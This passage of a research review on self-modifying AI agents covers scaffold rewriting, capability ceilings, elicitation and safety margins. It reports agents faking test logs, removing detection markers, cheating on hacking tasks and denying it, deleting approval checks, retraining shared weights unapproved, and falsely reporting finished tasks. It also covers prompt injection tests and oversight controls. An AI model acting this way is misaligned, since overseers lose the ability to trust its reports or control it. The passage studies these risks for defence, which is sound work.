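Those figures show that self-rewriting can continue for a long time, but not that the agent keeps getting more capable. Razzhigaev and colleagues benchmarked frozen versions from a related line, with self-modification switched off, so there are no scores that track the agent over the 161 days. One such version scored 87.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 5, the best result reported on that test at the time. On SWE-bench Pro, Ouroboros solved 58.2% of tasks and Codex solved 59.4% with the same model, a difference that chance could easily explain.

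Even strong models seem to gain from rewriting their own scaffolds, so the changes don't only fix problems that weaker models have. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), six leading models each proposed and judged changes to their own scaffold without help from any other model. All six improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by between 5.6 and 9.2 points. Claude Opus 5 started at 84.5%, so even the smallest of those gains would eliminate more than a third of its failures. The gains are about as large as the comparisons of human-built scaffolds would suggest.

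### Moving a scaffold to another model

A user can also develop a scaffold with one model and run it with another. This matters for hosted models, because someone could carry out the whole search with a cheap open-weight model on their own computers and then connect the result to a stronger hosted one. The hosted model's developer would see none of the search. Both the Darwin and Mendel papers tested such transfers:

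| Scaffold developed with | Then used with | Test | First scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Darwin) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Darwin) | o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| o3-mini (Darwin) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Mendel) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 50.0% | 66.7% |
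| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Mendel) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 45.0% | 75.0% |

The improved scaffold helped in every case, but the gain ranged from about 1 to 40 points. Some of the largest gains started from unusually low scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.0% in a scaffold where the small Qwen model scored 68.3%, so that scaffold probably suited it badly, and part of its 30-point gain came from removing the mismatch. A developer can't estimate the effect on its own model from another model's gain.

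### Why the gains should eventually shrink

None of the runs whose scores can be tracked lasted more than 200 rounds, so they cannot show what happens in the long term. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues approach the question with a mathematical argument.

Suppose a score runs from 0 to 1 and an agent starts at 0.30. However many rounds it goes through, all its gains together can add up to at most 0.70. In general, if *V*₀ is the starting score and *η*ₜ is the gain in round *t*, then

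*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ 1 − *V*₀

If every round added at least 0.01, the agent would reach the maximum within 70 rounds. The gains therefore cannot stay above any fixed positive amount forever, and if every round brings some improvement, they must shrink towards zero.

The real limit may be well below 1. An agent with a fixed set of tools can make only certain kinds of edits to its work, and the best result it can reach with them is some level *B*, so it can gain at most *B* − *V*₀. Rewriting its scaffold may let the agent raise *B*. For example, once the agent in the online shop had saved a script for running the suspect code in isolation, it could check fixes that it couldn't check before. Steady gains require *B* to keep rising, but a rising *B* doesn't guarantee them, because each new tool may add less than the previous one.

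The conclusion about agents with fixed weights rests on two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of results that a model can reach, even though its weights do not change.
- The weights set a final ceiling, which the model cannot exceed with any scaffold it is able to build.

If both hold, the agent must level off eventually, but it could first improve quickly, or in bursts, for a long time. An auditor who confirms that nobody has retrained the model learns that the agent's improvement has a limit, but not how close the agent is to it.

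The results from self-rewriting systems support the first assumption but don't prove it. A higher score may mean that the agent can now solve tasks it couldn't solve before, or only that it now solves on the first attempt tasks that used to take it twenty. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish these explanations by holding the model fixed and varying only the scaffold, but they did not run it.

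The second assumption covers only scaffolds that the model itself can build. Users of a released model can also get scaffolds from human specialists or from a stronger model. Even if a model could never improve itself past a certain point with its own scaffolds, one from another source might improve it further.

A limit on a score is also different from a limit on an ability. No benchmark score can exceed 100%, so gains must eventually shrink even if the agent is becoming more capable at a constant rate. A measure such as METR's time horizon has no maximum, so the argument implies a limit on it only if we assume that the weights impose one. The paper acknowledges that its assumption of a fixed maximum might fail for an open-ended goal.

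A system that runs several agents and picks the best answer can do no better than its best agent could eventually do alone, though it may get there sooner. A majority vote can exceed that ceiling if the agents rarely fail on the same tasks. In the paper's experiment with 30 agents from one family of models, most of the agents failed on the same 23 of 55 tasks, so a vote would have got 42% of the tasks wrong. Agents built on models from different companies might share fewer failures, but the experiment did not include any.

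### Evidence from coding tasks and real work

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues collected two datasets to test whether agents level off in practice. In the first, agents had four rounds to try to fix each of 55 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The experiment compared two Claude models, Sonnet and the weaker Haiku, and three kinds of feedback between rounds. Five attempts at every combination of bug, model and feedback gave 1,650 runs.

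The score for a bug was the share of its tests that the best attempt so far had passed. For the stronger model, the average gain fell from 0.156 in the first revision to 0.068 in the second and 0.029 in the third. For the weaker model, it fell from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033. Most later rounds didn't change the result.

The argument predicts this pattern, but it could easily have another cause. A solved bug could not improve further, so it added a zero to the average in every later round, and the bugs that remained were harder. Of the stronger model's 275 runs in this part of the analysis, 113 still had room to improve at the first revision and only 49 at the last. The average would therefore have fallen even if the agent's ability to make progress on any given bug had stayed the same.

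The experiment also tested self-revision only, so the results say nothing direct about agents that rewrite their scaffolds.

The second set of data came from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. Shuffling the order of the changes removed the pattern, so a few large edits can't explain it. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers, from before they had AI tools, showed a similar decline. On average, each change was about 0.77 times the size of the previous one in the AI-assisted sessions and about 0.86 times in the human sessions. People usually write a lot of code at first and then polish it, whether or not they are near the limit of their ability. The amount of code changed is also a poor measure of progress, since one line can fix a serious fault.

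The data therefore leave the cause of the decline open, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say themselves.

Ren and colleagues' results bear more directly on self-rewriting, although they come from only a few runs. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first accepted rewrite raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added only 5 points in total, and two of them made the agent worse, so improvement seemed to level off. When Ren and colleagues started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the fixed model, most of the gain came later. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted rewrite, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. Anyone who stopped after the first rewrite would have concluded that the method barely worked.

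### Levelling off above a danger threshold

Even if the gains from each revision always shrink, an agent can become dangerous before it stops improving. The risk of a release therefore depends on how capable the agent becomes by that point.

Suppose the developer from the earlier hacking example has a model that solves 30 of 100 tasks, and the developer requires stronger safeguards once the score reaches 50. Two users run self-improving agents on that model. Both agents gain 10 tasks in the first round. After that, agent A gains half as much each round as in the previous one, and agent B gains 60% as much. The scores are averages over many runs, so they need not be whole numbers.

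| Round | Agent A: gain | Agent A: score | Agent B: gain | Agent B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 30.0 | – | 30.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 6.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 3.6 | 49.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 48.8 | 2.2 | 51.8 |
| Limit | – | 50.0 | – | 55.0 |

Agent A keeps approaching 50 but never reaches it. Agent B passes 50 in the fourth round, when its gains have fallen by almost four fifths. After two rounds the agents' scores differ by only one task, far too little for a tester to distinguish them on 100 tasks. A developer who sees gains of 10 and then about 5 has good evidence that progress is slowing, but can't tell whether the model will stop short of the threshold.

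Agent A's smooth curve also depends on its range of possible results not changing. If it writes a debugging tool in round 5 that lets it solve two more tasks, it also passes 50. Something like this happened in the original Darwin run, where one version partway through the search led to a burst of further improvements in its descendants. A few rounds of small gains are therefore weak evidence that an agent has finished improving.

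### What a stronger model might gain

How much a model gains from rewriting its scaffold may depend on its own ability. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model design its own improvement process as it went along. A strong model did better this way than with improvement methods whose steps people had fixed in advance, but a medium model did worse.

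The difference plausibly comes from the skill needed to improve a scaffold. A model has to work out why an attempt failed, think of a general remedy and build it without breaking anything else. A weaker model may do better when people have already laid out the steps, because poor choices about what to change waste its effort or make the agent worse. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that their own method helps only if the model can diagnose a failure from the record of an attempt.

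If the pattern is general, a developer could easily underestimate its next model. Suppose it lets its current model redesign its own scaffold, and the result works worse than a scaffold from its engineers. The developer would naturally conclude that self-rewriting adds nothing to the risk. But a somewhat more capable model might build a better scaffold than the engineers did, and its ability would then rise from both the better weights and the better scaffold.

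This is a reason for caution, not a forecast. Comparing a strong model with a medium one can't show where the change happens or whether it is sudden. Stronger models also need less help on familiar tasks, which tends to shrink the gain. The gain persists among the six leading models in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, but those results don't show whether it is growing.

A developer therefore has to repeat the experiment with each new model, letting it rewrite its own scaffold for enough rounds to catch late gains like those of Claude Opus 5.5. The developer should check safeguards as well as the final score, because a rewrite that makes an agent more capable can also weaken its safeguards.

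## Do a model's safety properties survive self-revision?

A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests in a developer's tests may refuse fewer in a different scaffold, because the scaffold supplies most of the text the model reads. An agent that adds notes to its memory or edits its own instructions changes that text for every later request, so the same weights can give a different answer to the same request.

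Some safeguards are outside the model. Suppose the agent in the online shop must ask a programmer before it opens customer records, and a few lines of control logic enforce this. An agent that can edit its control logic may delete those lines because asking slows it down, and the model would still pass every test it passed before.

An agent that only corrects its own draft carries less of this risk, because nothing it changes outlasts the task.

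*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes "misevolution", in which an agent changes itself to improve and the change has harmful results that nobody intended. This can happen without an attacker. The study covered changes to memory, tools, control logic and weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models. The two teams share several members, so the second study is not fully independent.

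### Memories that reward shortcuts

Many agents keep records of past tasks and the ratings each one received. When a new request comes in, the scaffold adds similar records to the prompt. If refunds have received high ratings, the model may start offering them to customers who never asked for one.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained an invented history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request for which the highly rated action was a bad choice. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a gunshot wound with reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the harmful, highly rated action in more than 60% of cases. None of the models chose it when the history was removed.

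Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their newer models. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across all 11.

| Scenario | No memories | With memories | With memories and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The safety reminder in the prompt undid most of the damage in the sales scenario but little of it elsewhere. Two models did worse there with the reminder than without it, although each model faced only about ten cases per scenario. In the earlier study, Shao and colleagues told models to treat the memories as references and make their own decisions, which lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

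Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any scenario, with or without memories, so a newer model can be free of the problem. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also strong models, chose the shortcut in every customer-service case. So a developer can't infer how its next model will behave from the model's general ability or from another company's results.

These percentages are poor estimates of how often a real agent would go wrong, because the researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut look attractive. In a more realistic experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, served simulated customers for 100 rounds and built up its own memory. Its behaviour stayed stable for the first 50 rounds, so a tester who stopped there would have found nothing wrong. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its behaviour had collapsed.

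Memories can also weaken refusals even when they have nothing to do with harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B attempt the SWE-bench Verified tasks for three rounds and write down general strategies. With those strategies in the prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. The attack success rate, the share of requests that produced the harmful result, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A reminder raised refusals to 66.9% and cut the attack success rate to 13.1%.

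This is closer to real products, since many coding agents save notes about what worked. Liu, Yu and colleagues did not repeat it, so it is unclear whether refusals would drop as much in the leading models of 2026.

*OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found some models in training had put unauthorised instructions to themselves in the summaries that let them continue a long task beyond the context window.

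#### Agents on a social network

Liu, Yu and colleagues found no loss of safety in an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw keeps its core instructions in a "SOUL" file that it can edit. The researchers let the agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment. They then tested the agents with 30 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages to hijack any agent that reads them.

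Four open-weight models were given a SOUL file that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten during its time on the forum, and the attacks succeeded less often on all four. Qwen3-32B improved the most, with its attack success rate falling from 53% to 33%, while two of the others improved by a single case each.

This is probably because the agents had been reading about security, the subject of 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts. On a forum full of bad advice, the same process might have made them less safe. The more capable models also edited their SOUL files much more, while the weaker ones mostly read posts and left their instructions unchanged. A starting file that stressed security made all the models less inclined to edit it. The experiment included no leading closed models, so it can't show whether they would edit their files even more.

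### Tools that the agent writes or fetches

Suppose an agent writes and saves a tool that unpacks archive files. The tool works well until someone sends an archive containing a file whose path points outside the destination folder, and unpacking it overwrites a system file. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks like this, in which a harmless first task prompts the agent to make a tool and a riskier second task prompts it to reuse that tool. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time.

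In about half of those failures, the saved tool had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent left out a check that the new situation required. Scanning each tool when the agent saves it would catch at most about half of the failures. Shao and colleagues suggest a second check whenever the agent reuses a tool, but they did not test either check.

Agents also fetch tools that other people wrote. The same study hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of them.

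The newer models were somewhat safer with their own tools but hardly better with fetched code. Liu, Yu and colleagues then added a reminder that both kinds of tool might be unsafe. Results for five of the models show how much its effect varied:

| Model | Fetched code: unsafe | With reminder | Own tools: unsafe | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 3% | 56% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 3% | 40% | 40% |
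| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 21% | 24% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 70% | 48% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | 87% | 40% | 52% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could evidently recognise the malicious code, but they seldom looked for it until prompted to. Adding one line to the prompt removed almost all of the risk from fetched code for these two models, but it didn't help Kimi K2 or stop Claude from misusing its own tools. Claude had also been the safest model in the memory test, so a model's safety under one kind of change is weak evidence of its safety under another.

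Coding agents download packages all the time, so this danger is realistic. But every test used a new malicious sample, while most packages agents install in practice are harmless. The figures measure how often an agent fails to notice a malicious package, and the overall risk also depends on how often it encounters one.

#### Trying again until the model agrees

An agent can also become less safe by changing its control logic. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues let an automatic search redesign the workflow around Qwen2.5-72B for 20 rounds, guided only by the workflow's score on short programming problems. The winning design generated three answers and had the model combine them or choose among them. After the redesign, refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The design looks harmless, and the best agent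 in the Darwin Gödel Machine run added a similar step.

Extra attempts could account for much of this. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of ending in a refusal, all three would do so only 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, though real attempts by one model are not fully independent. The selection step also favoured the most detailed answer, which is often the most harmful one when the request is malicious. In one case, the selected answer was a program that would contact an attacker's server, rather than one that only printed a message. Adding a reminder to consider safety during selection lowered the success rate only to 77.5%.

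The model was old and refused few requests to begin with. Allowing three attempts would reduce safety less in a newer model that refuses nearly every time, because all three would usually fail.

### Changing the test instead of the agent

A self-improving agent keeps the changes that raise its score. If it can edit the code or records that produce the score, doing so may be easier than getting better at the task.

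According to tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), the system in the Darwin Gödel Machine project produced fake logs that made it look as if it had run its tests successfully. It also removed the markers researchers had added to help detect such false claims. A detector that relies on these markers finds nothing once they are gone, so the system can appear more honest without being more honest.

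That was one case in a research system, but stronger models still try to game their tests. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it tested had sometimes cheated on its hacking tasks by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit to cheating.

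Those agents were not rewriting their scaffolds. In a system that does, selection can make an occasional cheat permanent. If one rewrite in a hundred games the test, and always outscores the rewrites that don't, a search that tries 100 rewrites has a 63% chance of producing at least one that does. If it does, the search will keep that rewrite and build on it.

An honest audit can find some of these problems. Razzhigaev and colleagues checked the records of 445 benchmark trials by their agent Ouroboros and found one that it had passed by taking a shortcut. It was supposed to set up a system that publishes files to a website, but it put the expected files on the site directly. On SWE-bench Pro, both Ouroboros and OpenAI's Codex sometimes found the published solution online or in a project's history. Excluding those tasks reversed the apparent result of the comparison between the two agents.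 Self-modification was off in these trials, so they don't show how often Ouroboros cheats when it can modify itself.

### Retrained weights

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an agent that replaced the model it was running on. The testing company used one copy of an open-weight model to power a coding agent and another to power an application that translated plain English into "kelp", a query language the company had invented. The application initially scored 0%.

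Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular didn't mention training. The agent concluded that the shared model was at fault, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The application and any later copy of the agent then ran on the new weights.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update.

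In one demonstration by Irregular, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Every service and agent that used the shared weights lost the refusal, including those unrelated to the original fault.

Companies run one open-weight model for several purposes, so the arrangement is plausible. But the experiment favoured retraining, because the agent had access to everything it needed to train and deploy a model, and the task involved a language that the model could not have learned before. Most companies would not give a maintenance agent all of that access.

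#### Why harmless training can remove refusals

A model's refusals can weaken even when its training data contains nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them. All of them became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. SEAgent, a computer-using agent that trained on its own failures, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

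The damage was also hard to repair. A round of safety training after Absolute Zero raised one model's safe-response rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute Zero. These models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were from earlier generations, so the size of the effect may be different in the leading models of 2026.

An agent can also retrain a model to make it safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in a model, such as deception and flattery, while preserving its general ability. The agents' best methods reduced all ten and also worked on tests that the agents had not optimised for. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

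The agents in that study had safety tests to optimise, while Irregular's agent was trying only to fix the application. A company that lets agents retrain models could include safety tests in the agents' target. This would protect the behaviour the tests cover, but the model could still lose a refusal that nobody thought to test.

Watching for training jobs may not be enough either. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a paper from November 2026, describes an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that edits its own weights without training. The ability appeared only in larger models, so it may become more common as open-weight models improve.

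### Safeguards inside self-modifying agents

Reminders are the easiest defence to add, but the agent may be able to edit the text that contains them. They can also lose their effect during a long task. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and it recommends testing models on tasks as long as those they do in real use. Most of the reminder experiments above, however, measured a single decision.

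#### Isolation

A stronger approach is to keep important controls where the agent cannot change them. Ouroboros has a separate supervisor program that starts and stops the agent. The operator's emergency stop goes to the supervisor first, so no change to the agent's code should block it. A spending limit is also kept outside the agent. Members of the public can talk to the agent but cannot order it to run commands or save code.

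Irregular's results support isolating agents from training tools and weights, since agents without that access were less likely to propose retraining. Irregular also recommends deciding separately whether an agent may change the model and whether the changed model may be deployed. Each permission can be reasonable on its own, but an agent with both can replace a model without anyone approving the replacement.

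Isolation often has gaps. In some early tests, Ouroboros could access its operator's home directory and leave files on the real desktop. Razzhigaev and colleagues fixed that fault, but say complete isolation would require a stronger sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach).

Ouroboros can also choose its own model. If it switched to a different provider's model, its ability and refusals could change while its tools stayed the same, so its designers record and audit any such switch.

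#### Reviewing changes and protecting files

Ouroboros takes a digital fingerprint of each proposed change before and after a panel of language models reviews it, and rejects the change if the fingerprints differ. This stops the agent from showing the reviewers one version and saving another. The panel judges changes against a written constitution, which the agent cannot alter with ordinary editing tools.

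In Hope, the copy that has been rewriting itself since February 2026, the panel had reviewed 1,522 attempted changes by August. It had recently been blocking 63.5% of them, but that rate doesn't show how many harmful changes got through. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that AI reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. In a cheaper mode, the panel sees only the change, and nobody reviews its effect on the rest of the program. The owner can also choose a mode that allows changes to protected files after review.

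Testers could plant harmful changes among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers miss. They could also check the tests by planting a change that fakes success and seeing whether the system rejects it.

#### Rollback

If a bad change gets through, the operator can restore an earlier version. Ouroboros keeps its code history for this purpose, and its recovery system once activated after the agent had deleted nearly all of its unsaved work. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in 161 days in which the agent resisted a shutdown. That is encouraging, but Hope is a single agent, and no copy ran without the controls for comparison, so nobody can tell how much each control contributed.

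Rollback works only if someone notices the problem and restores everything that changed. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents stored what they learned in six forms, including notes, logs, program code and the SOUL file. Restoring only the code would leave a harmful note in place, and the agent might read the note and make the same change again.

Unsafe practices can also spread to other agents before the operator acts. *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which 20 researchers worked with, and sometimes attacked, agents with command-line access. Unsafe practices passed between agents, and some agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed otherwise. An operator therefore needs to check the system itself before trusting an agent's report that it has undone a change, and to check any other agents it has interacted with.

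## How can tests before release allow for scaffolds not yet built?

Testers can put more work into elicitation to close part of the gap between their own agent and the ones users will build later. The safety margin, the distance testers require between the measured ability and the threshold, has to cover the rest.

### What a good elicitation effort involves

METR (2024) wrote example guidelines for this work, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers some of the same topics. METR called its advice informed guesswork because it had not yet run a full evaluation using the guidelines.

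Testers first need to know which attackers they are imitating, because attackers differ in how well they can build scaffolds, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they can buy. A lone criminal might spend a few hundred dollars, while a state agency can employ engineers for months. A company's policy can leave this vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one developer's framework with tying its testing effort to the attackers' resources, but asks for more detail on what those resources are. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the testing was sufficient.

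At a minimum, METR wants the scaffold to let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and keep track of a task too long for its context window. Testers who have several versions of the agent should use whichever scores highest. They improve it on practice tasks, then measure it on separate tasks they have set aside. If it does much better on the practice tasks, they have probably fitted the scaffold to those tasks.

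The token budget matters as much as the tools. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI now tests at several budgets and plots the results. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

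A flat curve is harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues point out that extra compute may not help with the task, or the test may prevent the agent from using it. For example, if a scaffold can't shorten the agent's records, a bigger budget doesn't help once the context window is full.

Testers also have to account for refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. METR expects a small amount of fine-tuning to remove most refusals, so it does not accept them as evidence that a model can't do a task. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing.

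Then somebody has to read the failed attempts. METR sorts them by how easily a user could fix the cause:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix the fault and rerun the task, or count it as solved |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to improve the agent on practice tasks, then accept the failures that remain |
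| Trade-off | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it on the practice tasks, or treat it as spurious |

In the hacking example, the developer's model solved 30 of 100 tasks. It might have solved only 18 in a first run, with seven of the failures caused by refusals and five by a faulty tool that crashed. If the testers fixed both problems and the model then solved those 12 tasks, its score would rise to 30, more than a third of the way from 18 to the threshold of 50.

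The scoring program can also be wrong. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran theirs on the known correct fixes for 50 bugs, it rejected 23. Without that check, a model could have fixed those bugs correctly and still been marked as failing.

At the end, METR asks the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Another team can later try to beat the score, and the testers can compare their projection with what agents later achieved. A developer that keeps these records learns how far its past margins fell short, which is better evidence for setting the next margin than a published figure.

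### What a person could draw out, and what the model might do itself

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two aims of elicitation, which testers pursue with much the same techniques. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that a person could get from a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerous the model itself might be after release if something in real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not, for instance because the model recognised a test and held back.

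A red team stands in for the human attackers, and the developer argues that the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to attempt an attack and have more skill per person. The team can't match everyone who writes open-source scaffolds, but it can read whatever they publish, as the terrorists can, and repeat the tests when better methods appear.

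This approach works only while the developer keeps the weights secure on its own servers and can still respond to a bad result. A developer that publishes the weights would need a red team able to do the work of the entire machine-learning research community for as long as people use the model, which Redwood Research thinks is probably impossible.

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds also make the headcount less meaningful. One attacker with such an agent can do far more engineering work than one person alone, so the red team needs the same kind of agent and at least as much computing power as the attacker.

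A larger red team does little to help when a model performs below its ability in tests. Testers instead have to use a version that they have good reason to think is performing as well as it can, usually one trained on the dangerous task or similar tasks.

### The safety margin as a calculation

The margin is easiest to calculate when ability and improvement are in the same unit. One option is effective training compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Let *D* be the factor by which effective compute would have to rise for the model to reach the threshold, *G* the compute-equivalent gain from new scaffolds before the next assessment, and *E* an allowance for error in the test. The developer can argue that the model will stay below the threshold if

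*D* > *G* × *E*

The model in the hacking example needs 20 more tasks to get from 30 to 50. Suppose results from earlier models suggest that each doubling of effective compute adds about 6.7 tasks. The model is then three doublings short, so *D* = 2³ = 8.

A margin of 8 is not enough if scaffolds may add the equivalent of 5 to 20 times the compute. A fivefold gain would raise the score to about 45, and a twentyfold gain to about 59. Even the fivefold gain would leave a factor of only 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 for errors in the test. To allow for both a twentyfold gain and a test that is wrong by a factor of two, the model would have to be 20 × 2 = 40 times below the threshold.

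The answer is very sensitive to its inputs. If each doubling adds 10 tasks, *D* is 4, and if it adds 5, *D* is 16. A developer usually has only a few comparable earlier models from which to estimate how many tasks each doubling adds. The range for *G* comes from 2023 work by Davidson and colleagues, which contains little on scaffolds and less on hacking.

Testers can also easily count the same gain twice. If the range covers the total improvement over a bare model, and the testers' scaffold already provides a fourfold gain, better scaffolds can add at most a further factor of 20 ÷ 4 = 5. A margin of 8 would then be barely enough. If the range covers improvements on top of the testers' scaffold, the full factor of 20 applies and the same model fails.

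Measuring the margin in hours avoids the conversion to compute but introduces other errors. METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to do each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model has a measured horizon of 10 hours and the threshold is 40, its true horizon could be 23 hours, and a gain of about 1.7 times would bring it to the threshold. Raising the token limit alone lengthened the horizon of the best models AISI tested about sevenfold.

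### SaferAI's forecast

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast *G* grows. They wanted to know how much a model released in one year would gain from techniques invented later. They did the work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk, to help judge models that might be published or stolen.

They started with the techniques that Davidson and colleagues had collected, added several more, and adjusted each gain for an imaginary "average task". Then they had to guess how well the techniques combine. When Toolformer appeared, their running total for tools was a factor of 9. Toolformer trains a model to use a calculator, a search engine and similar aids, and was worth a factor of 7 by itself. Because it overlapped with earlier tools, they raised the 7 to the power of 0.3 before multiplying, which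 gave a new total of 9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16. Simple multiplication would have given 63.

To combine the five categories of technique, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and shrank each one more than the last:

total = *C*₀ × *C*₁^0.6 × *C*₂^0.36 × *C*₃^0.216 × *C*₄^0.13

The final totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a gain of roughly 45,000, whereas multiplying them gives over 800 million. The difference comes almost entirely from the constant 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues chose by judgement.

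The total grew about tenfold a year. Other constants they considered defensible gave growth of 4 to 40 times a year. At those rates, an eightfold margin would last between 7 and 18 months, so the choice of one constant could determine whether a yearly assessment is frequent enough.

Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. The newer techniques in their data often use more computing power per answer, so part of the growth reflects higher spending. Published papers also tend to show a technique on the tasks that suit it best. And gains on one fixed model should eventually run out. No amount of later work would make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They thought this limit would keep GPT-2's gain below 10,000, less than a quarter of what their formula gives for all the techniques together.

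The forecast is a poor source for *G* today because its data stop in October 2023 and many of the techniques involve fine-tuning, which users of a hosted model often can't do. Its advice to hold a model fixed and track its raw scores as techniques improve is more lasting. A developer could keep last year's model and test it with this year's scaffolds on the developer's own hacking tasks to see how many points a year of outside work added.

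### Testing whether scaffolds extend a model's reach

Whether a better scaffold lets an agent solve new tasks, or only solve the old ones more reliably, matters for the margin, because an attacker can often make up for poor reliability by trying again. The experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed for telling these apart, but did not run, gives one fixed model four scaffolds in turn:

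- S0: the bare model
- S1: a way to run tests
- S2: test-running and code search
- S3: both of these, and the ability to save tools that the agent writes and reuse them in later rounds

Every scaffold gets the same tasks. Unlike in the team's earlier experiment, the agent goes through every round even after solving a task.

The main measure is coverage, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of *k* tries. Testers don't need to run a new batch for each value of *k*. If they make *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes a success is

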